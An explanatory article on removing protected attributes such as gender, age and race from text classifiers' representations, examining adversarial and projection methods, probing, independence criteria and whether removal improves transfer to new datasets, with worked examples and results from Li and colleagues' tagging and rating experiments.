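# Does removing protected attributes from representations make text classifiers transfer better to new datasets?

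## Protected attributes, text representations and transfer

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into categories. It might give a product review one to five stars, or mark a comment as abusive or acceptable. Developers build one by collecting texts that people have labelled and adjusting the program's numerical settings until its answers match the labels. The program turns each text into a vector, or list of numbers, and bases its answer on that vector alone. The vector is called the text's *representation*, and the part of the program that computes it is called the *encoder*.

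Representations often hold more information than the task needs. A second program can often predict a reviewer's gender or age from the numbers a classifier uses to predict the star rating. Both are *protected attributes*, characteristics of a person on which a decision should not depend. Researchers have developed several methods of *removal*, meaning any procedure intended to make the attribute unpredictable from the representation. Their usual motives are fairness and privacy, but some also expect a gain in accuracy. Li, Baldwin and Cohn argued in *Towards Robust and Privacy-preserving Text Representations* (2018) that clues about the author are seldom part of the language task, so a classifier without them should do better on texts from new sources.

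### From a review to a rating

Much of the early work used Trustpilot, a website where customers rate companies from one to five stars and write a short review. Many users also give their gender or birth year on a public profile. Johannsen, Hovy and Søgaard (2015) used a sentence from the site, "My husband especially likes the bath oils", as an example in *Cross-lingual syntactic variation over age and gender*.

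To rate it, a classifier first looks up a vector for each of the seven words. These vectors come from earlier training on a large body of text, which gives words with similar uses similar vectors. The encoder then combines the seven vectors into one of fixed length. Hovy (2015), in *Demographic Factors Improve Classification Performance*, illustrates a simple method with the phrase "that was cool" and toy vectors of four numbers per word. The first numbers in the three word vectors are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9. The representation contains their minimum (0.1), their maximum (0.9), their mean (about 0.47) and the values one standard deviation above and below the mean, followed by the same five values for each of the other three positions. Hovy's real word vectors had 100 positions, so every text became 500 numbers.

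Li and colleagues used an encoder that learns how to summarize a sentence. Its pattern detectors scan the sentence a few words at a time, and the encoder keeps the highest score from each detector. A final layer uses learned weights to compute a weighted sum of those scores for each of the five ratings, then picks the rating with the highest total.

A classifier can pick up a reviewer's gender from the text alone. The phrase "my husband" makes it more likely that a woman wrote the review, though most clues are weaker. Johannsen and colleagues compared reviews from eleven countries and found that men used numerals 32% more often than women, while women used pronouns 11% more often and used more intensifiers, such as "really" and "truly". Some of this probably reflects what people were reviewing, since men wrote most of the reviews of car lights and women wrote most of those of pet supplies.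 Either way, a classifier that responds to "really" or to pet food also picks up gender.

Ratings also differ between groups. Hovy found that women and people over 45 gave more positive ratings than men and people under 35. This is a *group-label link*, a statistical association between the protected attribute and the correct label. Where such a link exists, encoding gender makes predicted ratings slightly more accurate, so training encourages it. If the next dataset has a different link, relying on gender in the same way produces errors. Gender is then a *confound*, meaning that it is associated with the label in the training data but isn't part of what the task is about.

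Information about the author can sometimes help a classifier. Hovy also used separate classifiers for men and women, on data with equal numbers of positive, neutral and negative reviews. Using gender this way, rather than hiding it, raised the average F1 score (a measure of accuracy that counts both missed cases and false alarms) very slightly, from 61.92 to 62.16.

### Removal by an adversary

One family of removal methods changes how the encoder learns. Li and colleagues attach a second classifier, the *adversary*, which reads the same representation and predicts the author's gender. Each classifier has a loss, a number that grows as its predictions get worse. Training works on a single quantity:

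task loss − λ × adversary's loss

The encoder and the rating classifier are trained to minimize this quantity, while the adversary is trained to maximize it. Because the adversary's loss enters with a minus sign, maximizing the quantity makes the adversary better at predicting gender. The weight λ sets how much hiding gender counts relative to predicting the rating.

The usual way to train both sides at once is gradient reversal, which comes from Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*. A gradient gives, for every setting in the program, how much the loss would rise if that setting rose a little. Ordinary training moves each setting a small step the other way. Gradient reversal adds one extra layer between the encoder and the adversary. When a review goes through the program, this layer passes the representation on unchanged, the two classifiers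 make their predictions, and the program computes both losses. Corrections then travel backwards. The rating classifier's settings move to lower the rating loss, and the adversary's settings move to lower the adversary's loss. But when the adversary's gradient reaches the extra layer on its way to the encoder, the layer multiplies it by −λ. For each setting of the encoder the update is therefore:

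new setting = old setting − μ × (task gradient − λ × adversary gradient)

Here μ is the step size. Suppose μ is 0.1, λ is 1, the task gradient is 0.5 and the adversary's gradient is 0.2. The setting falls by 0.03, compared with 0.05 if the model were trained on ratings alone. If the setting affected only the gender prediction, its task gradient would be zero and it would rise by 0.02, making gender slightly harder to predict.

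Ganin and Lempitsky designed the method for transfer, but their second classifier predicted which of two image collections a picture came from, and training included unlabelled pictures from the new collection. When the second classifier predicts the author's gender instead, there is less reason to expect better transfer. An encoder that learns similar representations for men's and women's Trustpilot reviews has still not been trained on any text from the new dataset.

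The method remains in use on large language models, where a poor choice of λ can make the output much worse. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to summarise hospital notes while hiding the patient's recorded race. After 2,000 training steps, raising λ from 0.02 to 0.50 cut ROUGE-L overlap with the reference summaries from 14.34 to 7.24 without making race harder to recover. A simple classifier identified race about 23% of the time at both settings, compared with 20% for guessing. The best result came from stopping early, at step 1,200 with λ at 0.02, when the classifier's accuracy was close to guessing and the overlap was 14.54.

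### Removal by projection

Another family of methods leaves the encoder unchanged and edits the representations it produces. For example, if each review were a point on a plane, women's reviews might tend towards the upper right and men's towards the lower left. A linear classifier, which can only draw a straight boundary, finds the direction that best separates the two groups. Projection then flattens all the points along that direction, so the classifier can no longer separate the groups.

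Real representations have hundreds of dimensions, and several directions may encode the attribute. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) therefore train a new linear classifier after each projection, project out its direction too, and repeat until no linear classifier predicts the attribute better than always guessing the most common group. Later methods replace this loop with a single formula. Developers then retrain only the final layer on the edited representations.

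This avoids the instability of adversarial training, but it protects only against classifiers that draw straight boundaries. In a test on word vectors, 35 rounds reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-associated from female-associated words from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network, which can draw curved boundaries, still reached 85.0%. The remaining gender information may not matter while the layer on top is linear, but it matters a good deal if someone later uses a more flexible classifier there.

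### Probes and leakage

Researchers use a *probe* to check whether removal has worked. They freeze the encoder, compute representations for texts whose writers' attributes are known, train a new classifier to predict the attribute from those representations, and test it on held-out texts. *Leakage* is the probe's accuracy above chance, which is usually the accuracy of always guessing the most common group. In Li and colleagues' *baseline*, the same model trained without removal, a small classifier identified the reviewer's country 53.4% of the time, against a chance level of 20%. It identified gender 66.9% of the time, but 62.3% of the reviews came from one gender, so leakage was 4.6 percentage points.

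The adversary's score is a poor substitute for a probe, because the encoder has been trained to defeat that adversary and a new classifier may still detect the protected attribute. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, therefore train a separate probe once the encoder is finished. They also warn that unbalanced data can make the probe's accuracy misleading. If men wrote 80% of the positive texts and women 80% of the negative ones, a probe that detects only sentiment will get gender right 80% of the time. Elazar and Goldberg avoid this by training and testing the probe on data with equal numbers of each combination of task label and protected attribute.

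Probing results also depend on the choice of probe and of vector. A flexible probe can memorise chance patterns in its training data, as Belinkov (2021) explains in the review *Probing Classifiers*, and one check is to test how well it learns randomly assigned labels. In Liu and colleagues' early-stopped model, a probe predicted race from the vector at the last word of the prompt with accuracy close to the chance rate of 20%, but was right about 32% of the time when given an average over all the prompt's words.

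Comparing leakage across datasets is even harder, because some texts contain fewer clues to the protected attribute. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes reading a probe's score against a floor (what simple features of the input predict) and a ceiling (the most that the whole input could reveal). In a simulated task where both were known, moving to new data cut the probe's score from 0.64 to 0.40. But the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the model recovered about the same share of the available range as before. A drop in leakage on a new dataset could likewise come from the texts rather than from removing the attribute.

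Representations from newer models still reveal protected attributes. In *Hidden Signals in Language*, Agarwalla and Sayer (2026) applied simple classifiers to an off-the-shelf encoder's representations of Reddit comments. The classifiers predicted gender, age group and country better than always guessing the most common class, although Agarwalla and Sayer had first searched for promising combinations of forum and trait. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) reports age estimates for 300 synthetic authors, made from under 0.2% of a Qwen language model's internal state without access to the text. The average error was 6.56 years, compared with 11.30 years for always guessing the median age.

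A probe cannot establish whether the classifier uses the attribute, which Belinkov calls a main limitation of probing. In *It's How You Ask* (2026), probes on Llama-3.2-3B recovered the gender of the name at the end of a message about 72% of the time, yet changing the name had no effect on the model's output. Gender-associated wording, which probes detected with over 96% accuracy, did affect the output. This is one reason to also measure performance on new data, which depends on how the classifier uses its representation.

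### Marginal and conditional independence

A protected attribute can be "unpredictable from the representation" in two senses. *Marginal independence* means that the representation has the same distribution in every group, so no probe, however strong, could distinguish women's reviews from men's. *Conditional independence* requires this only among examples with the same correct label. The representations of five-star reviews must have the same distribution for women and men, but the distributions over all reviews may differ if women give five stars more often.

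Each condition guarantees a fairness criterion for any classifier that uses only the representation. Marginal independence gives *demographic parity*, where the classifier makes positive predictions at the same rate in each group. Conditional independence gives *equalized odds*, where the groups have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018) set out both criteria in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*.

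Suppose 80 of 100 reviews by women are positive, and 60 of 100 reviews by men. A classifier that makes no mistakes satisfies equalized odds, so conditional independence does not force any errors. But the same classifier violates demographic parity. To satisfy marginal independence, a classifier would have to label the same share of each group's reviews positive, and whatever that share was, at least 20 of the 200 labels would be wrong on average.

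Both families of removal methods can target either condition. Madras and colleagues give the adversary the correct label as an extra input when they want equalized odds, and withhold it when they want demographic parity. They also prove that a strong enough adversary limits the unfairness of every classifier built on the representation, because a classifier that favours one group is also a crude detector of that group, and the best adversary detects the group at least as well. For projection, Ravfogel and colleagues note that gender may be unpredictable across a whole set of biographies but still predictable among those of nurses, so they fit each round's classifier on a single profession.

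If every group has the same mix of labels, conditional independence implies marginal independence. Elazar and Goldberg argue in an appendix that, on their balanced data, equalized odds also follows when the attribute can't be predicted from the representation, but the reverse implication does not hold. For example, a representation could be a single digit that is the correct answer for every man and a coin flip for every woman. If half the correct answers in each group are positive, the digit reveals nothing about gender, but the classifier is right for every man and wrong for half the women.

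### Three meanings of transfer

Researchers use "transfer" for at least three outcomes, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for another. Each experiment below is therefore labeled as testing dataset transfer, encoder transfer or fairness transfer.

*Dataset transfer* means running the same classifier, unchanged, on texts from another source. Li and colleagues did this with a program that labels parts of speech, testing it on song lyrics, subtitles and tweets in African-American Vernacular English. Removal improves transfer if it raises *out-of-domain* accuracy, which is accuracy on data from a different source than the training data. *In-domain* accuracy, measured on held-back data from the original source, can stay flat or fall while out-of-domain accuracy improves.

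In *encoder transfer*, developers keep the encoder and train a new classifier on top of it. Madras and colleagues froze an encoder trained on patient records and reused it to predict ten kinds of insurance claim. Others also *fine-tune* the encoder (train it further on the new dataset), which may bring back the removed attribute. Because the new classifier learns from new labelled examples, it can correct for a misleading link between group and label in the old data, which a classifier reused unchanged cannot do.

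*Fairness transfer* concerns whether a gap between groups that removal narrowed on the original data stays narrow on new data. Madras and colleagues also measured this on the same ten tasks. Fairness and accuracy can transfer differently. If a classifier's accuracy drops ten points for both men and women on a new dataset, the gap between them stays the same even though the classifier performs much worse.

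## Why removing an attribute could help on new data, and when it should not

Li and colleagues expect removing protected attributes to help on new data because no training dataset represents every kind of writer. Suppose a dataset contains many sentences by one cheerful person. A classifier can easily predict positive sentiment by recognising that person's style, perhaps more easily than by working out what each sentence means, but this is useless on sentences by anyone else. Li and colleagues expect gender, age and location to cause the same problem on a larger scale.

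Others had made similar arguments about text. Landeiro and Culotta (2016) found in *Robust Text Classification in the Presence of Confounding Bias* that accuracy can fall rapidly when a confound's influence changes between training and test data. In one setting, adjusting for the confound raised accuracy from 60% to 81%, although their method controls for the confound statistically rather than removing it from a representation. Landeiro and Culotta (2018) explained in *Robust Text Classification under Confounding Shift* that developers often ignore the problem because accuracy should be only slightly affected if the confound's influence stays the same. Tsvetshop's *Demoting Spurious Confounds in Text Classification* extends the argument to topics, such as mentions of Sweden in a classifier that guesses an author's native language.

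Removal helps in this way only if the classifier uses the attribute, the link between group and label differs enough in the new data, and removal preserves the useful information. A small example with invented numbers shows how much each condition matters.

### A worked example

Suppose women and men write equal numbers of reviews on a website. In the training data, 80% of the women's reviews and 20% of the men's are positive. The classifier can identify the author's gender from the text and can also use a wording cue (words like "great" or "awful") that matches the correct label 75% of the time. The cue is equally reliable for women and men, for positive and negative reviews, and on every website.

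Suppose 80 of 100 reviews by women are positive and 20 are negative. Negative wording appears in 20 of the positive reviews and 15 of the negative ones, so a woman's review with negative wording is still more likely to be positive. Likewise, a man's review with positive wording is more likely to be negative. The most accurate classifier therefore ignores the wording, labels every woman's review positive and every man's negative, and is right 80% of the time.

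On a second website, half of each group's reviews are positive, and the same classifier scores 50%. On a third, the link is reversed, with 20% of women's reviews and 80% of men's positive, and the classifier scores 20%. A classifier that uses only the wording scores 75% on all three.

Removing gender lowers accuracy by five points on data like the training data. It helps on new data only if predicting from gender would be right less than 75% of the time there. If the link weakened only slightly, to 77% of women's reviews and 23% of men's, the classifier that uses gender would still do better. Discarding information cannot raise the best achievable accuracy on data distributed exactly like the training data, so a gain there would mean the baseline was poorly trained.

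The link also has to be strong in the training data. If 60% of women's reviews and 40% of men's had been positive, the most accurate classifier would have labeled reviews by their wording, and removing gender would have changed none of its labels. Real classifiers combine many clues of varying strength, so a weak link mostly affects texts whose wording is ambiguous. On Hovy's Trustpilot reviews, using the author's gender raised F1 by only about a quarter of a point, which suggests that removing gender would have had little to correct.

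These figures are for dataset transfer. The results differ for encoder transfer if the encoder represents both gender and wording. When the link has vanished, the new final layer learns to use the wording and scores 75%, the same as it would with gender removed. When the link has reversed, the layer learns the opposite gender rule and scores 80%, five points more than it could without gender.

### Removing gender without removing sentiment

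So far, removal has meant deleting gender and keeping the wording, but the two are correlated. Women write more of the positive reviews in the training data, so positive wording appears in 65 of every 100 women's reviews (60 positive and 5 negative) and in 35 of every 100 men's. Someone who saw only the wording could guess the author's gender correctly 65% of the time.

Conditional independence allows an encoder to keep positive wording as a cue. Whether the author is a woman or a man, 75% of positive reviews and 25% of negative reviews have positive wording, so the classifier is still 75% accurate.

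Marginal independence does not permit it, because the cue is more often positive for women. If the encoder had only the wording, it would have to discard the cue, and the classifier could only guess. An encoder that also detects gender can do better by treating the two groups differently. For example, it can randomly flip 15 of the 65 positive cues in women's reviews to negative, and 15 of the 65 negative cues in men's reviews to positive. Half of each group's reviews then get a positive label. This "parity rule" scores 62% on the training data, the highest score possible under demographic parity with these two clues.

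The table compares the three classifiers as the link between gender and sentiment changes. Each column heading gives the percentage of women's reviews that are positive, which is also the percentage of men's reviews that are negative.

| Classifier | Training link (80%) | Weaker link (70%) | No link (50%) | Reversed link (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows gender | 80% | 70% | 50% | 20% |
| Follows wording | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
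| Parity rule | 62% | 65% | 69% | 76% |

The parity rule improves as the link weakens and performs best when the link reverses, because it is biased against women's positive reviews and men's negative ones. It hides gender from anyone who sees only its output, but it needs the author's gender to do so. It beats the gender rule only when the share in the column heading falls below about 66%, while the wording rule does so below 75%.

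Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved a general limit on classifiers that satisfy demographic parity. Let q be the share of reviews that such a classifier labels positive, which is the same for both groups. Since 80% of women's reviews are positive, at least |0.8 − q| of its labels for women must be wrong. For men the figure is at least |q − 0.2|. Whatever q is, the two add up to at least 0.6. In general:

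women's error rate + men's error rate ≥ |women's positive share − men's positive share|

With groups of equal size, the average error in the example is at least 30%, so accuracy cannot exceed 70% even if the classifier has access to every correct label. The parity rule is less accurate than that because it relies on an unreliable wording cue. If a classifier satisfies parity only approximately, the minimum sum of the two groups' error rates falls by the remaining gap between their shares of positive predictions. A 20-point gap would reduce it from 0.6 to 0.4.

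The limit applies to the sum of the two groups' error rates, so overall accuracy can still be high when one group is small. If women wrote 90% of the reviews, a classifier that got all of theirs right and 60% of the men's wrong would have an overall error rate of 6%.

Zhao and Gordon also trained a classifier on the Adult dataset, taken from the 1994 US census, to predict whether someone earned at least $50,000 a year. In the data, 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women did. Without an adversary, overall error was 15.7% and the gap between men's and women's shares of positive predictions was 18.9 points. An adversary with a weight of 5 cut the gap to 3.2 points and raised the error to 16.6%. Raising the weight to 50 cut the gap only slightly more, to 2.8 points, but increased the error to 20.1%.

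The theorem didn't require that increase, since the baseline's error rates for men and women already added up to 0.275, well above the 0.197 minimum for exact parity. The heavy adversary probably damaged other useful information. The experiment and the theorem's cap on training accuracy both concern data from one source, so neither addresses transfer.

More recently, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, found a clear difference between the two kinds of independence in experiments on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks. In the main comparison, they widened the difference between groups by discarding half the positive examples from the group that had fewer of them. They measured AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. On a Dutch census dataset, AUROC fell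 from 0.90 to 0.89 with conditional independence and to 0.71 with marginal independence. Across the tabular datasets, marginal independence lowered AUROC by between 0.07 and 0.19. On the X-rays, both kinds lowered it by only about 0.01, but removal was incomplete, since probes could still recover the patient's sex to some extent.

The two conditions also differ in what happens to fairness when the link changes. A group's share of positive predictions depends on how many of its members have a positive label:

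share predicted positive = base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

In *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, Asiaee and Aryan (2026) study the case where only each group's base rate (the share of the group whose correct label is positive) changes, while texts with a given label and author group look the same as before. A fixed classifier then keeps its true and false positive rates in each group, so if it satisfies equalized odds in training, it also does on the new data. Demographic parity usually doesn't carry over, because they prove that a classifier that is better than chance in each group can satisfy it both before and after the change only if the groups' base rates move in one particular ratio. In the worked example, the parity rule labels half of each group's reviews positive in training, but 38% of women's and 62% of men's once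 the link vanishes.

Parikh and colleagues observed this in a test of fairness transfer, where they trained on data with equal base rates and tested on data where those rates were increasingly unequal. The gap in positive predictions grew from 0.02 to 0.19 with marginal independence, while the gap in error rates stayed small with conditional independence, moving from 0.05 to 0.03.

### A failed probe and a better classifier

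Researchers can judge removal by whether a probe fails to recover the attribute or by whether the classifier does better on new data, but success on either test doesn't imply success on the other.

No probe can recover gender from an encoder that gives every review the same vector, but that encoder is useless on any dataset. The parity rule is a less extreme case. No probe could recover gender from its output on the training data, but it scores 65% on the website with the weaker link, five points less than the gender rule. By contrast, a probe can recover gender from the wording rule's cue 65% of the time in training, yet the wording rule beats the gender rule by 25 points where the link vanishes.

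If the data were balanced as Elazar and Goldberg recommend, the same cue would not predict gender. Some probes learn patterns specific to one sample, which Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2019) examined in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*.

This is a practical problem for removal methods, because adversarial training and projection both rely on a classifier that predicts the attribute. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that such a classifier can pick up task information even when the attribute's own features would be enough for perfect accuracy. For example, a linear classifier trained to maximize the margin between the groups will also use sentiment if that widens the margin.

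Suppose each review has two coordinates. The first is 1 for positive sentiment and −1 for negative, and the second is 2 for women and −2 for men. A probe that used only gender would find the direction (0, 1), and projecting it out would leave sentiment unchanged. But suppose the probe also uses some sentiment and finds the direction (0.6, 0.8). Projecting that out moves a woman's positive review from (1, 2) to (−0.32, 0.24), and a man's from (1, −2) to (1.6, −1.2). A final layer that uses only the first coordinate would have labeled both reviews positive before the projection, but now labels the woman's negative. Gender is still recoverable from the edited points, so the procedure runs a second round, which removes all the remaining information.

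Kumar and colleagues tested this on classifiers that did not use the attribute because they were trained on examples from a single group. Removal should not have affected these classifiers. One task was predicting the sentiment of tweets after removing the author's race, and another was predicting whether a tweet mentions another user after removing gender. In both, repeated projection reduced accuracy to below 60% whenever the attribute and the label were correlated in the data used for removal. Stopping early didn't always help. On synthetic text where the attribute and task labels agreed 80% of the time, the classifier depended more on the attribute when its accuracy began to drop than it had before removal. The final layer stayed fixed in these runs, whereas developers usually retrain it after projection.

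Adversarial training had a different weakness. Kumar and colleagues used it to try to remove information about negation words, such as "never", from a classifier that decides whether one sentence contradicts another. The probe's accuracy stopped falling at about the level that the correct label alone would give. Successful removal would give the same result, because the label can be used to guess the attribute. But the classifier's errors on examples that broke the usual pattern showed that it still depended on negation. The probe's accuracy therefore could not show whether the attribute's features had been removed.

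A model can perform better on new data even if the protected attribute was not removed. Training against an adversary constrains the model in a general way, which can reduce overfitting whatever attribute the adversary predicts. Parikh and colleagues suggest that some of the benefits in earlier studies came from this effect, because the methods had not fully removed the attribute. To test this, researchers could train a second model against an adversary that predicts randomly assigned labels. If that model improved just as much, hiding the protected attribute would not explain the improvement.

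### When conditional independence keeps errors stable

In the worked example, the wording rule has the same accuracy on every website. *Fairness and Robustness in Anti-Causal Prediction* (Makar and D'Amour, 2022) shows that this follows from conditional independence under certain assumptions about how the data arise. The paper's main example is diagnosing pneumonia from chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as the protected attribute.

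They assume that both the label and the attribute affect the input, but neither affects the other. For example, pneumonia and sex both change an X-ray, and the two may be correlated because of something else, such as which patients a hospital sees. They also assume that the label affects the input only through certain features, that these features do not depend on the attribute once the label is known, and that a classifier could in principle recover them from the input. In the reviews example, the wording cue plays this role. Finally, every combination of label and attribute in the new data must also appear in the training data.

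The new data can then have any link between attribute and label, as long as the overall share of each label stays the same and the process that produces the inputs doesn't change. A classifier's *risk* is its average loss. Makar and D'Amour write it as a weighted average over the four combinations of label and group. For reviews:

risk = P(positive) × [P(woman | positive) × loss on women's positive reviews + P(man | positive) × loss on men's positive reviews] + the same expression for negative reviews

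When the link changes, only the shares of women and men among reviews with a given label change. If the classifier's output is conditionally independent of gender given the label, its average loss on positive reviews is the same for women and men, and so is its loss on negative reviews. Changing the shares therefore doesn't change the risk. The gender rule, however, is always right on women's positive reviews and always wrong on men's positive reviews, so its accuracy depends entirely on the shares.

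Constant risk does not in turn guarantee conditional independence, but Makar and D'Amour prove that the best classifier with constant risk does satisfy it. This classifier uses only the features that the label affects. They also prove that this classifier violates marginal independence whenever the attribute and label are linked, provided the label affects the classifier's average output. Under these assumptions, an adversary that enforces marginal independence pushes the model away from the best classifier with constant risk.

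A classifier's risk can be constant across datasets and still be high, as it is for a classifier that guesses at random. So the proof supports the transfer argument only where a classifier that ignores the attribute is accurate enough to beat the baseline on the new data.

To test the theory, Makar and D'Amour selected 21,232 X-ray studies, each showing either pneumonia or no abnormality. They sampled the training data so that 90% of the pneumonia patients were women and 90% of the healthy patients were men. They then built six test sets in which these shares ranged from 10% to 95%. This is a controlled test of dataset transfer because all the images come from one collection.

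They compared an ordinary neural network with three versions trained to make the representations of women and men similar. These versions used a penalty based on the statistical distance between the two groups' representations instead of an adversary. The ordinary network performed best when the link matched the training data, but its performance fell quickly as the link weakened and reversed. The version that enforced marginal independence learned the opposite dependence on sex, much as the parity rule does with gender.

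The version that directly enforced conditional independence still depended on sex to some extent. It had to compare women and men separately among patients with and without pneumonia. With these proportions, a batch of 64 images would contain on average only two men with pneumonia, too few for a reliable comparison. The third version avoided this by reweighting the data so that sex and pneumonia were no longer correlated, then comparing all the women with all the men. In this training set, a man with pneumonia would get a weight of about 6.6 and a woman with pneumonia about 0.4. This version did worse than the ordinary network on data like the training set, but it did best on the test sets that differed most from the training set.

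Whether the theory applies to text depends on where the labels come from. A star rating fits fairly well, because a customer is satisfied or dissatisfied before writing the review. It fits less well if women and men express satisfaction differently, since the useful features then depend on gender. Makar and D'Amour give a similar exception from medicine, where heart conditions look very different on the electrocardiograms of children and adults.

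When annotators judge whether a comment is abusive, the text determines the label. Makar and D'Amour cite Victor Veitch and colleagues, who show that marginal independence can be compatible with the best robust classifier in some cases of this kind. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (Behnam and Wang, 2026) distinguishes three causal structures and matches each to a different requirement. When the label causes the input, the representation should be independent of the data source among examples with the same label. Of the other two structures, one requires the representation to be independent of the source overall, and the other requires the label to be independent of the source once the representation is known. Enforcing the wrong requirement can discard useful information. Behnam and Wang propose a method for choosing among the three automatically, but it needs training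 data from several sources that differ in suitable ways.

### The 2025 claim that learning biases are equivalent

*When Are Learning Biases Equivalent?* (Mehta, 2025) treats unfairness, reliance on misleading correlations and sensitivity to changes in the data as versions of one problem, which might seem to support the transfer argument. It measures all three by the information that a classifier's prediction gives about an attribute when the correct label is already known. For a protected attribute, this measure is zero exactly when the classifier satisfies equalized odds.

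This is a reasonable definition. The survey *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) similarly notes that some methods for handling different data sources produce equalized odds if the "source" is a protected group. But Mehta also claims that two problems with similar amounts of bias will have similar accuracy on their worst-performing group, even if one involves photographs and the other text. The measure alone cannot guarantee this. In the worked example, the wording rule and a coin flip both have zero bias, but the rule scores 75% and the coin flip 50%.

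The proof has a serious mistake. It treats Fano's inequality, which gives a minimum for a classifier's error rate, as if it gave a maximum. Suppose gender completely determines the correct label and a classifier gets every label wrong. Its bias is zero by the paper's definition, and the stated bound puts its error rate at zero, but the error rate is actually 100%.

Mehta also derives a formula that converts the strength of a misleading correlation, α, into an equivalent class imbalance. With equal numbers of positive and negative labels, the ratio is (1 + α)/(1 − α). In the worked example, α is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, which gives a ratio of 4 to 1, the same as the ratio of positive to negative reviews by women in that data. When groups and labels are both balanced, the formula only restates the correlation within one dataset, so it is not evidence about a new dataset.

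The experiments are hard to reconcile. The paper reports a 5.1-point difference in worst-group accuracy between CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, and CivilComments, a set of online comments, but its own results for the two datasets differ by 10.1 to 11.7 points, depending on the training method. It also reports that a method trained on CelebA reached 77.8% worst-group accuracy on the Adult census records without retraining, but does not explain how an image classifier would process tabular data on jobs and education.

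Even if these results were sound, they would not show whether removing a protected attribute helps a classifier on new data. Mehta compares methods that reweight the training examples or retrain the final layer, and none of them removes a protected attribute from a representation.

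## Review ratings and part-of-speech tagging with author traits removed

Li and colleagues tested the removal of author traits on two tasks: predicting the star rating of a review, and labeling each word in a sentence with its part of speech. The rating experiment used only Trustpilot reviews, but the part-of-speech experiment included data from a new source. Removal raised accuracy on that data by 4.4 to 6.8 percentage points, which is the paper's evidence for better transfer.

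### The tagging experiment

A part-of-speech tagger labels each word as a noun, verb, pronoun and so on. It needs context, because "likes" is a verb in "my husband especially likes the bath oils" but a noun in "the photo got fifty likes". The result comes from a task closely related to the text classification discussed so far, but a tagger classifies individual words rather than whole texts.

The encoder was a bidirectional LSTM, a type of neural network common before transformers. One LSTM reads the sentence forwards and another reads it backwards, each updating a vector after every word. To tag "likes", the tagger joins the forward vector, which covers "my husband especially likes", to the backward vector, which covers "likes the bath oils" read in reverse. A final layer then picks the tag.

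Li and colleagues attached two small adversaries, one for the author's sex and one for age (under 35 or over 45). Both read the forward vector after the last word and the backward vector after the first, since each of these covers the whole sentence. Training minimized:

tagging loss − 0.001 × sex adversary's loss − 0.001 × age adversary's loss

A weight of 0.001 makes the reversed gradient very small. In the earlier gradient reversal example, where the task gradient was 0.5 and the adversary's was 0.2, the setting would fall by 0.04998, compared with 0.05 without the adversary. Settings that affect only the adversary's predictions still move in the direction that makes those predictions worse, but slowly.

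The dataset was also small, with only 600 Trustpilot sentences, each with hand-assigned tags and its author's sex and age. In each of ten rounds, Li and colleagues trained on about 480 sentences, used 60 for development and tested on the remaining 60. Because 480 sentences are too few to train a tagger from scratch, they pre-trained it on the Web English Treebank, a larger collection of tagged web text.

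Li and colleagues tested dataset transfer on texts in African-American Vernacular English (AAVE), none of which they had used in training. Jørgensen, Hovy and Søgaard (2016) had collected the texts in *Learning a POS tagger for AAVE-like language* because taggers trained on newswire do much worse on such material. In *A Test Suite for Evaluating POS Taggers across Varieties of English*, Jørgensen and Søgaard describe the sources as lyrics by black American hip-hop artists, subtitles from the television series *The Wire* and tweets from the southeastern United States.

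| Test data | Accuracy without removal | Accuracy with removal | Gain in points | Share of errors eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustpilot, women | 90.9% | 92.2% | 1.3 | 14% |
| Trustpilot, men | 91.1% | 92.1% | 1.0 | 11% |
| Trustpilot, over 45 | 91.4% | 92.3% | 0.9 | 10% |
| Trustpilot, under 35 | 89.9% | 92.0% | 2.1 | 21% |
| AAVE lyrics | 73.7% | 80.5% | 6.8 | 26% |
| AAVE subtitles | 81.4% | 85.8% | 4.4 | 24% |
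| AAVE tweets | 59.9% | 65.4% | 5.5 | 14% |

The gains on AAVE are several times larger in percentage points, but the baseline also made many more mistakes there. As a share of the baseline's errors, the improvement is the same on tweets as on women's Trustpilot reviews. By this measure, the improvement on lyrics and subtitles is larger than for any Trustpilot group, but only slightly larger than for the under-35s.

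Removal also narrowed the accuracy gap between age groups on Trustpilot from 1.5 points to 0.3. The AAVE texts have no information about their authors' sex or age, so the experiment could not test whether gains in fairness transfer to them.

Even with author traits removed, the tagger mislabeled more than a third of the words in tweets. Labeled examples of the dialect help far more. Hugging Face's *bert-finetuned-AAVE-PoS*, a newer model trained directly on the AAVE data, reached 93.6% on its own evaluation set, although its encoder was also much stronger.

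### The rating experiment

For the second task, Li and colleagues predicted a review's rating, one to five stars, from its text. They kept only reviews in English and sampled 10,000 from each of five countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Denmark and France), so that a random guess at the country would be right 20% of the time. The encoder was the pattern-detector network described earlier. They trained it with no adversary, with one adversary for age, sex or country, and with all three, again with a weight of 0.001.

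The table gives the F1 score for ratings on the test data, followed by how often a classifier could identify each attribute from the representation.

| Attributes removed | Rating F1 | Age identified | Sex identified | Country identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1 | 65.3% | 66.9% | 53.4% |
| Age | 40.1 | 61.1% | 65.6% | 41.0% |
| Sex | 39.9 | 61.8% | 62.9% | 42.7% |
| Country | 40.2 | 62.2% | 66.8% | 22.1% |
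| All three | 40.2 | 61.8% | 62.5% | 28.1% |
| *Most common class* | – | 57.8% | 62.3% | 20.0% |

With all three adversaries, leakage fell from 33.4 points to 8.1 for country and from 4.6 to 0.2 for sex, but only from 7.5 to 4.0 for age. These scores come from the adversaries rather than from separate probes, so the true leakage may be higher.

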